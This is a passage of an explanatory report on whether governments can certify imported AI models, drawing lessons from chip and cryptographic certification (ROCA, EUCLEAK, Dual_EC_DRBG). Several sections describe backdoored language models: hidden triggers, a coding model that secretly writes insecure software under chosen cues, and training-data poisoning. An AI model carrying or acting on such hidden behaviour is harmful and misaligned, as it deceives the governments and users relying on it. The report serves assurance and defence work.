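# Can a government certify that an imported AI model is trustworthy?

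## What a certificate for an AI model would have to claim

Many of the AI models that public bodies use come from other countries. Public bodies in the United States use Chinese models, those in Europe use American models, and those in most other places use both. Governments would like to check these models before relying on them, as they already check imported chips, encryption products and telephone equipment. One way to do this is certification, in which an authorised body formally states that a named version of a product met specified requirements. Whether this can work for an AI model depends on what the certificate must cover.

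A finance ministry that wants to summarise letters from taxpayers might download a foreign model and run it on its own servers. A foreign ministry that wants a stronger model for drafting and translation might rent one, in which case its staff's requests travel to the supplier's computers abroad and the answers are sent back. Both kinds of buyer exist. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as its foundation, according to Fedasiuk (2026) in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*.

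### Weights, training and the two forms of supply

The finance ministry downloads mostly a file of numbers, called weights. A language model turns its input into output through a long chain of arithmetic, and the weights used in that arithmetic determine how the model behaves. A large model has many billions of them. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. The developer then trains the model further on example answers and ratings, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Anyone who has the weights can continue the training with their own data, which is called fine-tuning. This makes models hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a firm can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and pass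 it on inside another product without disclosing its origin.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A hosted model stays on the computers of its supplier or a third party, and customers use it over the internet.

Running a model locally removes two risks. The first is having to send data outside the building. Each request to a hosted model carries the user's question, background material and often the earlier conversation, up to about 100,000 words for one DeepSeek model, according to Fedasiuk. The second is that the supplier can alter or withdraw a hosted model overnight. The finance ministry's local copy stays the same until the ministry replaces it.

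Running an imported model locally does not remove what it learned in training, or the risk that the file itself is malicious. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), issued with British, American, Japanese and other agencies, describes attackers who add malicious code when a model is packaged for download, so that the code runs as soon as someone loads it. File formats that cannot carry executable code prevent most of these attacks, but they do not change learned behaviour. A locally run model can also still cause harm beyond the machine it runs on if a ministry connects the model to its e-mail or installs software that the model wrote.

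How much an examiner can see also depends on how the model is supplied. A laboratory that has the weights can study them directly and run as many tests as its resources allow, but with a hosted model it may see only the replies. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study of how organisations obtain AI, found that customers who rent hosted models may have little or no view of how the supplier built them, what data it used, or how it updates them. In its survey, 78 percent of participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, though only 18 people responded.

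### Four claims inside "trustworthy"

Assurance means the grounds for confidence that a system does what its supplier claims and nothing harmful besides. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, define it in much the same way, and add that the system must suit the values and the particular use of the organisation deploying it. A minister who asks whether an imported model is trustworthy is usually asking for more than that, and for several things at once:

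- this is the file that someone examined;
- it meets a stated requirement;
- it contains no hidden function;
- its supplier will stay reliable.

Evidence for one of these is of little use for the others.

To certify the file, the examiner runs the model's weights through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short string that changes if a single number in the file changes. The finance ministry computes the string for its own copy and compares the two. A digital signature also ties the file to whoever holds the signing key. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI models, recommends these checks against an attacker who swaps the real weights for a poisoned set. As the Australian guidance explains, the hash check verifies a copy against its source but can't detect changes made before publication. It also fails once the ministry fine-tunes the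 model, because the string no longer matches.

The foreign ministry cannot do even this, because it never holds the file. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, so an audit's conclusion may mislead within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

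A certificate for an AI model needs a written requirement that the model could fail. In aviation, for example, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find that neither the EU's AI Act nor the American standards agency's risk framework gives a number for acceptable risk. They propose that a public authority fix in advance the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs for which it must hold. A laboratory would then calculate an upper bound on the model's true failure rate.

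If a laboratory tests a model on *n* randomly drawn inputs and sees no failure, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Certifying fewer than one failure in 10,000 requests therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and certifying fewer than one in a billion takes about three billion. Levy and Perl's tools need fewer tests because they extrapolate from how close the model came to a wrong answer, but Levy and Perl acknowledge that the statistical assumption behind this does not always hold.

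Either way, the bound applies only to inputs like those the laboratory sampled, which is an important limitation for language models. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which leading models switched between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20 percent when the form of a harmful request changed slightly but its meaning did not. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes mathematical guarantees that would avoid this problem because they hold for any prompt. So far they cover a single feature or layer of a model and have not yet been extended to a whole system.

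A supplier may already have a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. It covers the organisation's leadership, planning, controls and internal reviews. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) stresses that this is different from assessing a product, and *CEDAR-42001* (2026) notes that conformity with the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system.

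A certificate that a model has **no hidden function** would make a claim about every possible input, including those nobody has thought of, and random testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose someone trained a model to misbehave on seeing one particular string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so 30,000 laboratory tests would almost certainly miss the trigger, and the failure rate the laboratory certified would still be correct. Levy and Perl exclude hostile attacks from their method for a related reason, because the method treats failures as random accidents, whereas an attacker chooses the input. Fedasiuk concludes that "no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor" even in a mid-sized model. To do better, an examiner would need a full account of what the weights do, or a backdoor-free copy to compare them with.

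A claim that the supplier is reliable is a forecast of how the company and the government above it will behave. The evidence is what a bank or a security service would collect: who owns the firm, which laws bind it, what it promises in the contract and how it has behaved. The Australian guidance warns that ownership and control can change. Laboratory tests cannot measure any of this, and a perfect result would not prevent a cut-off like the one in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to disable two hosted models for all customers. The finance ministry is less exposed, but it will still want the next version from the supplier.

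### Flaws, slants and backdoors

Behaviour a buyer does not want can get into a model in different ways, and a certifier needs to know which ways the certificate is meant to exclude.

A flaw arises by accident, when a model learns from training data that contains errors or too little of something. For this reason, the Australian guidance lists poor or biased data separately from poisoned data and marks it as not an attack.

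A slant is a tendency that the supplier built in and that appears whenever the subject comes up. It need not be secret. Chinese rules of 2023, as Levy and Perl summarise them, require generative AI services that can influence public opinion to adhere to "core socialist values". An American developer's decisions about what its model should refuse are a slant in the same sense. Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying form of tampering, because an evaluator can bring it out by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. It is harder to agree on what a neutral answer would be, and they expect any official verdict on bias to be contested.

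A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone planted to appear only under chosen conditions. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that writes subtly insecure software only when it detects both an American codebase and a second sign, such as a particular company's name. A developer whose tests never contain both would see nothing wrong. They also describe a more advanced backdoor that makes a model work for an attacker's interests in all sorts of situations, without any trigger. They judged that models at the time could not do this but might soon.

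Someone who doesn't work for the supplier can plant a backdoor in its model. Much training data comes from the public internet, and Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. An honest supplier, foreign or domestic, can therefore ship a compromised model without knowing it, so a favorable assessment of the supplier does not establish that the model is trustworthy.

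In practice, deliberate backdoors are hard to tell apart from accidental flaws, because a model's weights don't record anyone's intention. If a laboratory finds a security hole in one of a thousand programs a model has written, the cause may be bad examples in the training data or a trigger that the laboratory happened to hit. A certifier who promises "no backdoors" is therefore making a claim about motive as well as behaviour. A promise about behaviour alone would be easier to check, though it needs a list of the behaviours it covers.

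### What there is to compare a model with

Ordinary software often has such a list in its specification, which states precisely what the system should do. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, the developer must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and the code back to a requirement. This tracing exposes code that has no requirement, which is where one would look for a hidden function.

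Nobody can trace a learned model in this way. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an aviation study of neural networks, CoDANN II, in which the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper emphasizes that a model may answer the same question differently each time. The finance ministry can largely prevent this, because it controls its own copy and can turn off the random choice of words. The larger difficulty seems to be that the ministry would still have no document setting out the correct summary of each taxpayer's letter.

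Part of the model's job can be specified. The ministry can require that a summary stay under 200 words and never contain a bank account number, and a laboratory can test both requirements. But the same model can also translate poetry, write software and discuss medicine, and its developer never wrote down what it should do in most of those cases. Mathematical proof does not solve this problem. Levy and Perl describe researchers who proved exact safety properties for an aircraft collision-avoidance network with about 300 neurons, but the method becomes unworkable beyond a few thousand. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would first have to state the property to be proved.

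Without a specification, an examiner can sometimes use a trusted reference, meaning a copy, design or earlier version known to be sound. A chip inspector may have the design drawings, but the references available for an AI model are weaker. Comparing hashes shows only whether the ministry's file matches the publisher's, and the publisher's file may itself be untrustworthy. An earlier version helps only if someone had good reason to trust it. Even then, further training can change a great many weights by small amounts, so an examiner can't read the differences like edited lines in a program.

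The Australian guidance suggests reproducible builds, in which the developer releases the components and instructions, and the user rebuilds the model and checks that the result matches. For a large language model, the supplier would have to hand over all the training data, and the user would have to pay to repeat the whole training run. Repeating a large training run also seldom produces a model that is identical to the last digit.

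### Who examines, and who pays

Certification usually involves four parties: a supplier that makes the product, a laboratory that examines it, a certifier, and a user who relies on the result. The certifier, a government agency or a government-authorised body, sets the rules for laboratories, reviews their reports and issues the certificate. Commonly the supplier picks and pays the laboratory, and the user pays only through the price of the product. A strict laboratory then risks losing business to a lenient one. Some AI rules don't require a laboratory at all. Levy and Perl cite legal research finding that providers under the EU's AI Act largely certify themselves.

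To address the payment problem, Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

Even with better incentives, the supplier would still know far more than anyone else. Powell and Oswald found that government bodies often understand the AI systems they plan to deploy less well than the companies selling them, and that those companies have too little reason to be open. They propose that supplier and customer assemble the evidence together, and that the contract require disclosure. However, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the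 company only at the highest. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

The foreign ministry has a contract to bargain over and can refuse to buy without an audit. The finance ministry has no contract because it took a file that the supplier gives away, and the supplier has little reason to pay for a laboratory on the ministry's behalf. According to Powell and Oswald, a government with no relationship to the supplier has to gather and judge all the evidence itself. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre already works this way, running Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers without asking the developers for special access, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*.

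## Common Criteria and the certified chips that were flawed

When governments buy chips for passports and identity cards, they often rely on Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. It already has much of what a certificate for an AI model would need: written claims, specialised laboratories, state supervision, and agreements between countries to accept each other's results. Security chips are also easier to evaluate than AI models, because each chip has a narrow job and its maker holds the complete design. Even so, researchers found serious flaws in chips from Infineon, a large German manufacturer, in 2017 and again in 2024, after laboratories had passed them at high assurance levels.

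### From claim to certificate

The supplier begins by writing a Security Target, which identifies the product, describes the threats it should withstand and the conditions of its use, and lists the security requirements it is supposed to meet. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) lets the supplier define these requirements itself or adopt a Protection Profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a category of products, such as passport chips. Profiles make products easier to compare, but industry may write those too. Eurosmart, the European digital security industry's association, says in *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) that it developed the latest profile for security chips and that Germany's information security agency, BSI, certified it.

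A licensed laboratory then examines the product against the target. BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026) describes this process for an Infineon smart card chip. The target covered threats including leakage of secret keys, physical probing and manipulation. It left some duties to Infineon's customers, such as handling keys properly in the software they write for the chip. The laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, repeated tests Infineon had done, added its own, and then attacked the chip without success. BSI, the national certifier, then reviewed the laboratory's work and issued a certificate that is valid for five years and only for the listed versions and configurations.

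Evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, describe how deeply the laboratory examines a product. At EAL1 it mainly tests whether the product works as documented. By EAL4 it also studies the design and some of the source code, and at EAL7 the developer must support the design with formal mathematics. A separate scale, AVA_VAN 1 to 5, describes how strong an attacker the chip must resist. The Infineon chip passed at EAL5 with several additions and AVA_VAN 5.

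A higher level means that the laboratory examined the supplier's claims more closely, not that the product is more secure. Suppose one product passes at EAL6 on the sole claim that it records who used it, and another passes at EAL4 on the claim that it resists physical attack. The first claim was examined more closely, but the second product may protect against far more. European rules slightly limit a supplier's choice of level. According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the applicant should document the intended use and its risks so that the assessor can judge whether the chosen level is suitable.

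The certificate also leaves out things a buyer might expect it to cover. BSI did not rate the strength of the chip's cryptographic algorithms, though it marked those that fall below a general security threshold. It also stated that neither it nor any organisation recognising the certificate guarantees or endorses the product. Because attack methods improve, BSI recommends a new assessment about once a year for users whose risk management needs up-to-date results.

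### Whose certificates count abroad

A government that imports a chip would like to rely on the exporting country's certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement of 2014, member countries accept each other's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the product exactly follows a profile the members developed together. BSI's *Cybersecurity Certification EUCC-3087-2026-02-0001* (2026) shows that the laboratory evaluated another Infineon chip at EAL6, but the recognition mark covers components only up to EAL2. A government outside Europe can still read the report and trust the evaluation above EAL2, but the arrangement does not require it to.

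The United States prefers fixed protection profiles to high assurance levels. Suppliers to its national security agencies generally need their products evaluated against a government-approved profile, which leaves them less room to choose their own claims.

The European Union has replaced its members' separate schemes with a common one called EUCC. Certificates could first be issued under it in February 2025, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *One Year of EUCC*, an article by the product-evaluation company atsec, reports that the national schemes have been barred from issuing new certificates since March 2026. EUCC has two levels, "substantial" for AVA_VAN 1 and 2 and "high" for AVA_VAN 3 to 5. Suppliers may not certify their own products, and they must sell only products "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined. Laboratories and certifiers need accreditation,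 and for the "high" level they also need a national authority's approval.

EUCC is still changing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) requires ENISA to publish the Security Target behind every certificate, so buyers can see what the supplier claimed. Viou's *EUCC* (2026) describes a January 2026 proposal to speed up the adoption and upkeep of European certification schemes. Countries outside the EU recognise EUCC certificates under certain conditions, but ENISA says full mutual recognition will take further work.

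### ROCA: weak keys from a certified chip

Many identity cards sign documents with RSA, a method that depends on two very large prime numbers. The card keeps the primes secret and publishes their product. Anyone who could work out the primes from the product could sign as the cardholder, so the primes have to be unpredictable. In 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues) showed that the primes generated by Infineon's software library were too predictable. The library built each prime from a formula, most likely to save time on a slow chip, and only part of the result was random. For the shortest keys, a 256-bit prime contained 99 bits of randomness.

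The researchers combined this knowledge with the mathematician Don Coppersmith's existing method for reconstructing a prime from partial information. The flaw became known as ROCA, for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack". Breaking a key of the common 2048-bit length would take at most about 140 processor-years, or roughly $40,000 of rented computing at the time, and half that on average. *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis* (Svenda, 2025) gives more than six million billion processor-years for a properly random key. The attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the card.

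Laboratories had evaluated chips with this library at EAL5 with additions, and others had validated them under FIPS 140-2, the American standard for encryption modules. The flaw was easy to miss partly because a weak key encrypts and signs correctly, so a test that compares the chip's answers with known correct ones does not reveal it. The weakness showed up in statistics over large numbers of keys. In an earlier study of such keys, the researchers had noticed that dividing Infineon's primes by small numbers gave unevenly distributed remainders, and from this they worked out the formula without seeing any code. The formula also left a mark in the public key that a laptop could detect in microseconds. Their detector flagged all of three million affected keys and none of a million keys from other software.

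It is less clear how much the laboratory saw. Nemec and colleagues, citing a 2015 BSI report, write that even for certification the library came only as object code, which machines run, without the source code that programmers write. But such reports list what customers receive, and the 2026 report also lists Infineon's libraries as object code, so the laboratory may have seen more than customers did. Current European rules require the supplier to provide source code where the evaluation needs it.

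The limits of the certificate may matter more. If the earlier evaluations also did not rate the strength of algorithms, nobody was clearly responsible for checking whether the formula produced strong keys. In Estonian slides from the weeks after the disclosure, Ansper (2017) concluded under the heading "Certified is not Secure" that a certificate does not establish that a product withstands all known and unknown threats.

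Estonia was badly exposed because its citizens use their cards for tax forms, company business and voting. Nemec and colleagues sampled the keys of 130,152 citizens and found 71,417 of them (55 percent) vulnerable. All 4,414 cards they sampled from e-residents, foreigners with an Estonian digital identity, were also vulnerable. Since the sample covered about a tenth of citizens, they estimated that the country had at least hundreds of thousands of vulnerable keys. They could count vulnerable keys only because Estonia runs a public directory of keys. For most other countries, they had a handful of cards or none. In 2017 they estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. Svenda, one of the discoverers, now puts the number at one to two billion chips.

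The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017 and disclosed it publicly in October. On 3 November the Estonian authorities blocked the vulnerable cards and began renewing their digital credentials nationwide. Officials had seen no sign of identity theft by then, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Estonia had bought a component that a larger country's agency had certified, and it learned of the flaw through university researchers who had no part in the certification.

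### EUCLEAK: a leak that survived 80 evaluations

Unlike ROCA, the flaw that *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes in the same company's chips cannot be put down to a gap in what the laboratories had to examine. The secret leaked through the chip's physical behaviour, which is exactly what laboratories test for when they attack smart cards.

The flaw is in another signature method, ECDSA. For every signature, the chip generates a new secret number and does a kind of division with it. On Infineon's chips, the time this took depended on the number. Roche held a small probe near the chip, recorded its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes, and used the timing to work out the secret number and then the permanent key. He demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device that people plug into a computer to log in to their accounts. An attacker who borrowed a YubiKey could copy its key, return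 the device unnoticed, and then log in as the owner if they also had the owner's password.

Roche counts about 80 evaluations of the vulnerable software at AVA_VAN 4 or 5 between 2010 and 2024, and nearly 30 lighter reviews of changes. His table of certificates includes the M7892 B11 chip design, which BSI certified five times between 2012 and 2020. That design was available with the library version that Nemec and colleagues identified as the likely source of ROCA. The disclosure of ROCA in 2017 therefore gave everyone involved a reason to examine this family of chips more closely, but evaluators still had not found the second flaw when BSI issued the last of the five certificates.

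If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had even a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all of them would miss it would be below 2 percent. Either the chance was much smaller or the evaluations were far from independent, and there is evidence for both. BSI's 2026 report states that the laboratory reused results from the previous evaluation of the same chip. This saves a lot of work, but a step the first team overlooked may never be checked again. Roche also believes that he was the first to show an attack of this kind on this calculation. He quotes a 2020 research paper that treats the calculation as safe because no attack on it had been published. A laboratory that tests for known attacks would probably have passed it too.

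A fix to a certified product may itself need to be evaluated. Infineon told Roche in July 2024 that it had a working patch, but when he published in September, his company, NinjaLab, noted that to its knowledge the patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Until it did, a buyer who insisted on certified software would have had to keep the flawed version. heise online's *EUCLEAK* later reported that BSI had issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with updated software and was still analysing other products. The European amendment of December 2025 classes a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as a major change, which requires re-evaluation.

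### Who pays, and who answers for the result

Infineon was both applicant and sponsor for the 2026 evaluation of its chip. The supplier is usually the laboratory's customer, as it was here, which gives the laboratory an incentive to be lenient. When a laboratory misses a flaw, much of the harm falls on cardholders and the states that have to replace the cards, none of whom hired the laboratory. It therefore has little commercial reason to look for problems that the Security Target does not mention.

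The main safeguard is the certifier. BSI monitors each evaluation so that laboratories apply the criteria consistently, and it has no product to sell. But EUCC also allows private certifiers, and ENISA has announced a certificate at the "substantial" level from one in Spain. atsec, a company that has completed more than 238 evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes, now also runs a certification body. That body has approved the company's own laboratories in Sweden and Germany and will work with both. A supplier could then buy an evaluation and its review from the same group. National authorities must still authorise both the laboratories and the certification body for work at the "high" level, so the arrangement depends heavily on how closely those authorities supervise it.

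Nemec and colleagues object to another incentive, which is that a supplier can earn a better rating by keeping its design secret. A laboratory rates an attack partly by how hard it would be to carry out, and an attack counts as harder if the attacker cannot easily obtain the design. Secrecy slows attackers, but it also slows outside researchers, and meanwhile the supplier goes on selling flawed chips. Roche, for example, could not choose or read the keys inside a YubiKey, so he first had to find another card with a similar chip that he could program himself. The project took him two years, with long interruptions.

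The same facts can also support certification, because they suggest that these chips are hard to attack. Roche needed physical access, considerable skill and measuring equipment worth at least €10,000, and he still recommends the affected devices over alternatives without a security chip. It is difficult to say how much of the chips' strength is due to certification, because banks and passport offices would have demanded strong chips anyway. But a manufacturer that expects a laboratory to attack its product has a reason to build in defences beforehand.

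Certification also gives the buyer someone to hold to account. An EUCC certificate names a holder, who must monitor the product, report vulnerabilities to the certifier and maintain a procedure for disclosing them. If the holder doesn't, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. In 2017, before this scheme existed, the researchers knew which company to inform, and Infineon confirmed the flaw and notified affected parties. A ministry that downloads a free AI model may have no one to inform of a flaw or hold responsible for it.

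### A Security Target for a language model

Suppose the finance ministry from the previous section wanted a Common Criteria certificate for the foreign model that summarises its letters. Several parts of the Security Target would be fairly easy to write. It could define the product as a file of weights, identified by its hash, with a named version of the software that runs it and fixed settings. The rule that every copy must be strictly identical to the examined one suits such a file better than it suits most products. The Security Target could also set conditions of use, such as that the model has no internet connection and that an official reads each summary before acting on it.

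A laboratory can also evaluate the software around the model. The ministry might require that only authorised staff can submit letters, that the system records every request, and that a filter removes bank account numbers from summaries. Ordinary programs perform these functions, so the laboratory can test them and read their source code. It could also inspect how the supplier controls access to the weights during development and handles reports of flaws, since Common Criteria already covers such procedures.

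The model's learned behaviour is much harder to cover, because nobody has a specification of the correct summary for each letter. Higher evaluation levels would not help much. At these levels, the laboratory asks for more detailed design documents and checks that they match the product. A language model's supplier could provide the training program and a description of the network, which show how the weights were produced, but the laboratory could not learn from them what a given group of weights does.

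A laboratory could attack the model, as it attacks a chip, and report how much effort each attack took. It would have less experience with models than with smart cards, for which laboratories have built up a shared list of attack methods over many years. The European rules reserve AVA_VAN levels 4 and 5 mainly for smart cards and similar devices, hardware in protective enclosures, and a few other listed categories. A language model could reach those levels only as an exceptional case, with a national authority's approval.

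No known examination could confirm that a model contains no hidden behaviour, though such a requirement is easy to write. ROCA shows how a fault can go undetected when each output looks correct on its own, and a model that occasionally writes subtly insecure software could go undetected in the same way. The researchers found ROCA because they knew mathematically how the remainders of random primes should be distributed, and the remainders of Infineon's primes had a different distribution. Nobody has an equivalent description of how the programs or summaries of an untampered model should be distributed.

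BSI accepts applications from a developer, a vendor or a distributor, so a company that packages a free foreign model for government use could seek a certificate without the developer. But the company would have to supply the evidence, and much of that may exist only at the developer. If the ministry later fine-tuned the model on its own letters, the model would probably need a new evaluation. The foreign ministry's hosted model could need one with every update.

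A supplier might seek certification only for the parts that are easy to examine: the access controls, the log and the filter. The certificate would be accurate, but a minister could easily mistake it for a certificate of the model. Governments could reduce this risk by writing a Protection Profile for language models. The profile could list the behaviours a laboratory must test and the failure rate it may accept, and require the certificate to state that hidden behaviour was not evaluated.

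## FIPS 140 and the validation of cryptographic modules

Common Criteria lets a supplier write many of the claims that a laboratory will check. For encryption, the United States and Canada give the supplier much less choice, because every product has to meet the same published requirements, FIPS 140 (Federal Information Processing Standard 140). These requirements apply to cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, sign documents and create keys. A module can be a chip, a sealed box in a data centre or a software library inside a phone.

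NIST, the American standards agency, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which decides whether a module conforms to FIPS 140. Over 1,000 modules had active certificates in April 2026, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. A US federal agency that has to encrypt data must use a validated module. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

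The supplier hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and sends a report to the CMVP. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, government reviewers then read the documents, send questions back to the laboratory, sometimes ask for more tests, and issue a certificate once they are satisfied. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) write that the programme validates "third-party assertions", so it depends heavily on the quality of the laboratory's work. Laboratory testing is still better than the supplier's word alone. The US Department of Defense once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and a 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were not meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic (Schoemaker, 2024, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*).

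The CMVP accepts modules from any company in any country. In a 2018 notice in NIST's *Archived Notices*, it pointed out that a certificate does not override the US law that bars federal agencies from dealing with certain named companies. One of those companies, the Chinese camera maker Hikvision, nevertheless had a module in validation in November 2026, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. The CMVP therefore judges only the module, and Congress has decided separately which suppliers to exclude.

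### What the laboratory checks

The supplier first draws a boundary around the module and describes what is inside it in a public document called the security policy. The certificate covers only what is inside the boundary. This mattered in 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read the memory of web servers, sometimes including their secret keys. The flaw was in the part of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that manages connections. OpenSSL's validated module did not include that part, so a server could use a validated module and still leak its keys.

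Inside the boundary, the module must use algorithms that NIST has approved. The laboratory checks that the module implements them correctly, draws its random numbers from a good source, and protects its keys from creation to erasure. The module must also test itself and stop working if a test fails.

FIPS 140 has four security levels. Level 1 requires correct algorithms and ordinary production-quality parts. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show whether someone has opened the device. Level 3 requires the device to resist opening and to erase its secret keys if someone removes a cover. Level 4 extends this protection to attacks from any side and to attempts to disrupt the device with extreme temperatures or voltages. A higher level mostly means a better protected module, whereas a higher assurance level under Common Criteria means a closer examination. A module can reach different levels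 for different requirements. Apple, for example, has submitted the key-storing part of its chips for validation at level 2 overall and level 3 for physical protection.

### A test with one right answer

AES, the most common method of encrypting data, turns a key and a 16-byte block of input into a 16-byte block of output. NIST's specification of AES includes this example, written in hexadecimal digits:

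- key: 000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f
- input: 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff
- output: 69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a

Any module that implements AES correctly must produce exactly this output. Checking for it is called a known-answer test, and a single wrong digit is a failure. The laboratory runs many such tests, and the module repeats a few of them on itself before it uses the algorithm.

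There are 2¹²⁸ possible 128-bit AES keys, so a laboratory can test only a tiny fraction of them. A fairly small number of examples is still enough to catch programming mistakes, because AES mixes every part of the key and the input into every part of the output, and a mistake in one step usually corrupts a large share of all answers. But the tests would almost certainly miss a trap that appears with only one secret key, much as tests of an AI model can miss a hidden trigger. To find the trap, the laboratory would have to read the source code.

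Most requests to a language model have no known answer. Thousands of different summaries of a taxpayer's letter would be acceptable, for example. The finance ministry could fix the model's settings, record its replies to a set of letters, and check later that its copy still gives the same replies. This would help show that nobody has changed the model or the software that runs it, though small differences between processors can alter a reply. But the expected replies would come from the model itself, so matching them would not show that they were acceptable. A match in an AES test is evidence that the product is correct because the expected output comes from a specification that exists independently of any product.

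Some requests to a language model do have a single right answer, such as adding up the amounts in a letter. A laboratory can test these in the same way, but success on a few thousand sums is weaker evidence than success on a few thousand AES blocks. The laboratory knows the steps that AES must follow and can reason about how an error would spread, which it cannot do for a language model's addition because it does not know what steps the model follows.

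### Dual_EC_DRBG: a flaw in the standard itself

A module needs random numbers to create keys. Because truly random numbers are slow to collect, it usually gathers a small amount of randomness and expands it with a deterministic generator. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, which it updates each time it produces output. Anyone who learns the state can predict later output until the module adds fresh randomness.

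In June 2006 NIST published Special Publication 800-90, a standard with four approved generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point *P* by a whole number *s* means adding *P* to itself *s* times. The result, *sP*, is easy to compute, but no published method can recover *s* from it in practice.

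The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. If x( ) stands for the horizontal coordinate of a point, the generator works as follows:

- it updates its state from *s*₀ to *s*₁ = x(*s*₀*P*);
- it outputs x(*s*₁*Q*), leaving off the first 16 bits;
- it updates its state again, to *s*₂ = x(*s*₁*P*).

There is always a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Computing *d* from the two points is infeasible, but whoever generated them could have chosen *d* first. Someone who did so can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and multiply each resulting point by *d*. The correct guess gives the point *s*₁*Q*, and *d*(*s*₁*Q*) = *s*₁(*dQ*) = *s*₁*P*. The horizontal coordinate of *s*₁*P* is the next state, *s*₂. A little more output shows which guess was right.

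Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented this attack in a short 2007 conference talk. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing *d*, because nobody else could tell whether it did. NIST had published *Q* without explaining where it came from. A designer can dispel this kind of suspicion by deriving the constants from a public phrase with a hash function, which prevents anyone from choosing *d* beforehand. *Dual EC: A Standardized Back Door* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) quotes a 2004 e-mail in which a NIST cryptographer asked a colleague on the project where *Q* came from. The colleague replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating it differently.

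The standard let users generate their own points, but Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL project reported in 2013 that suppliers who wanted FIPS 140-2 validation had to use the published points, which were the suspicious ones.

Dual_EC_DRBG was also slow, and researchers had shown by 2006 that its output was slightly biased, so suppliers had little technical reason to prefer it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used product under a $10 million contract with the NSA. In September 2013, newspapers had published documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden about the agency's efforts to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the generator, and removed it from a draft revision of its standard in April 2014 and from the final version in 2015. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knows *d*.

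A laboratory that examined Dual_EC_DRBG during those years had to check whether a module followed the standard. If the module did, the laboratory was right to pass it, even with the possible backdoor. Validation therefore could not protect buyers from a flaw in the standard itself. This is a particular problem for a country that relies on FIPS 140 to check American equipment, because American agencies wrote the requirements. International adoption did not remove the risk, since an ISO standard included the same generator. A published list of tests for AI models would carry a similar risk. If the people who wrote it overlooked a harmful behaviour, or had a reason to leave it out, every certified model could have that behaviour.

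### Juniper: a description that did not match the product

Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Many organisations used these firewalls for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices. Part of the unauthorised code allowed an attacker to decrypt that traffic. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway and colleagues (2016) reconstructed how that code worked by examining years of ScreenOS releases.

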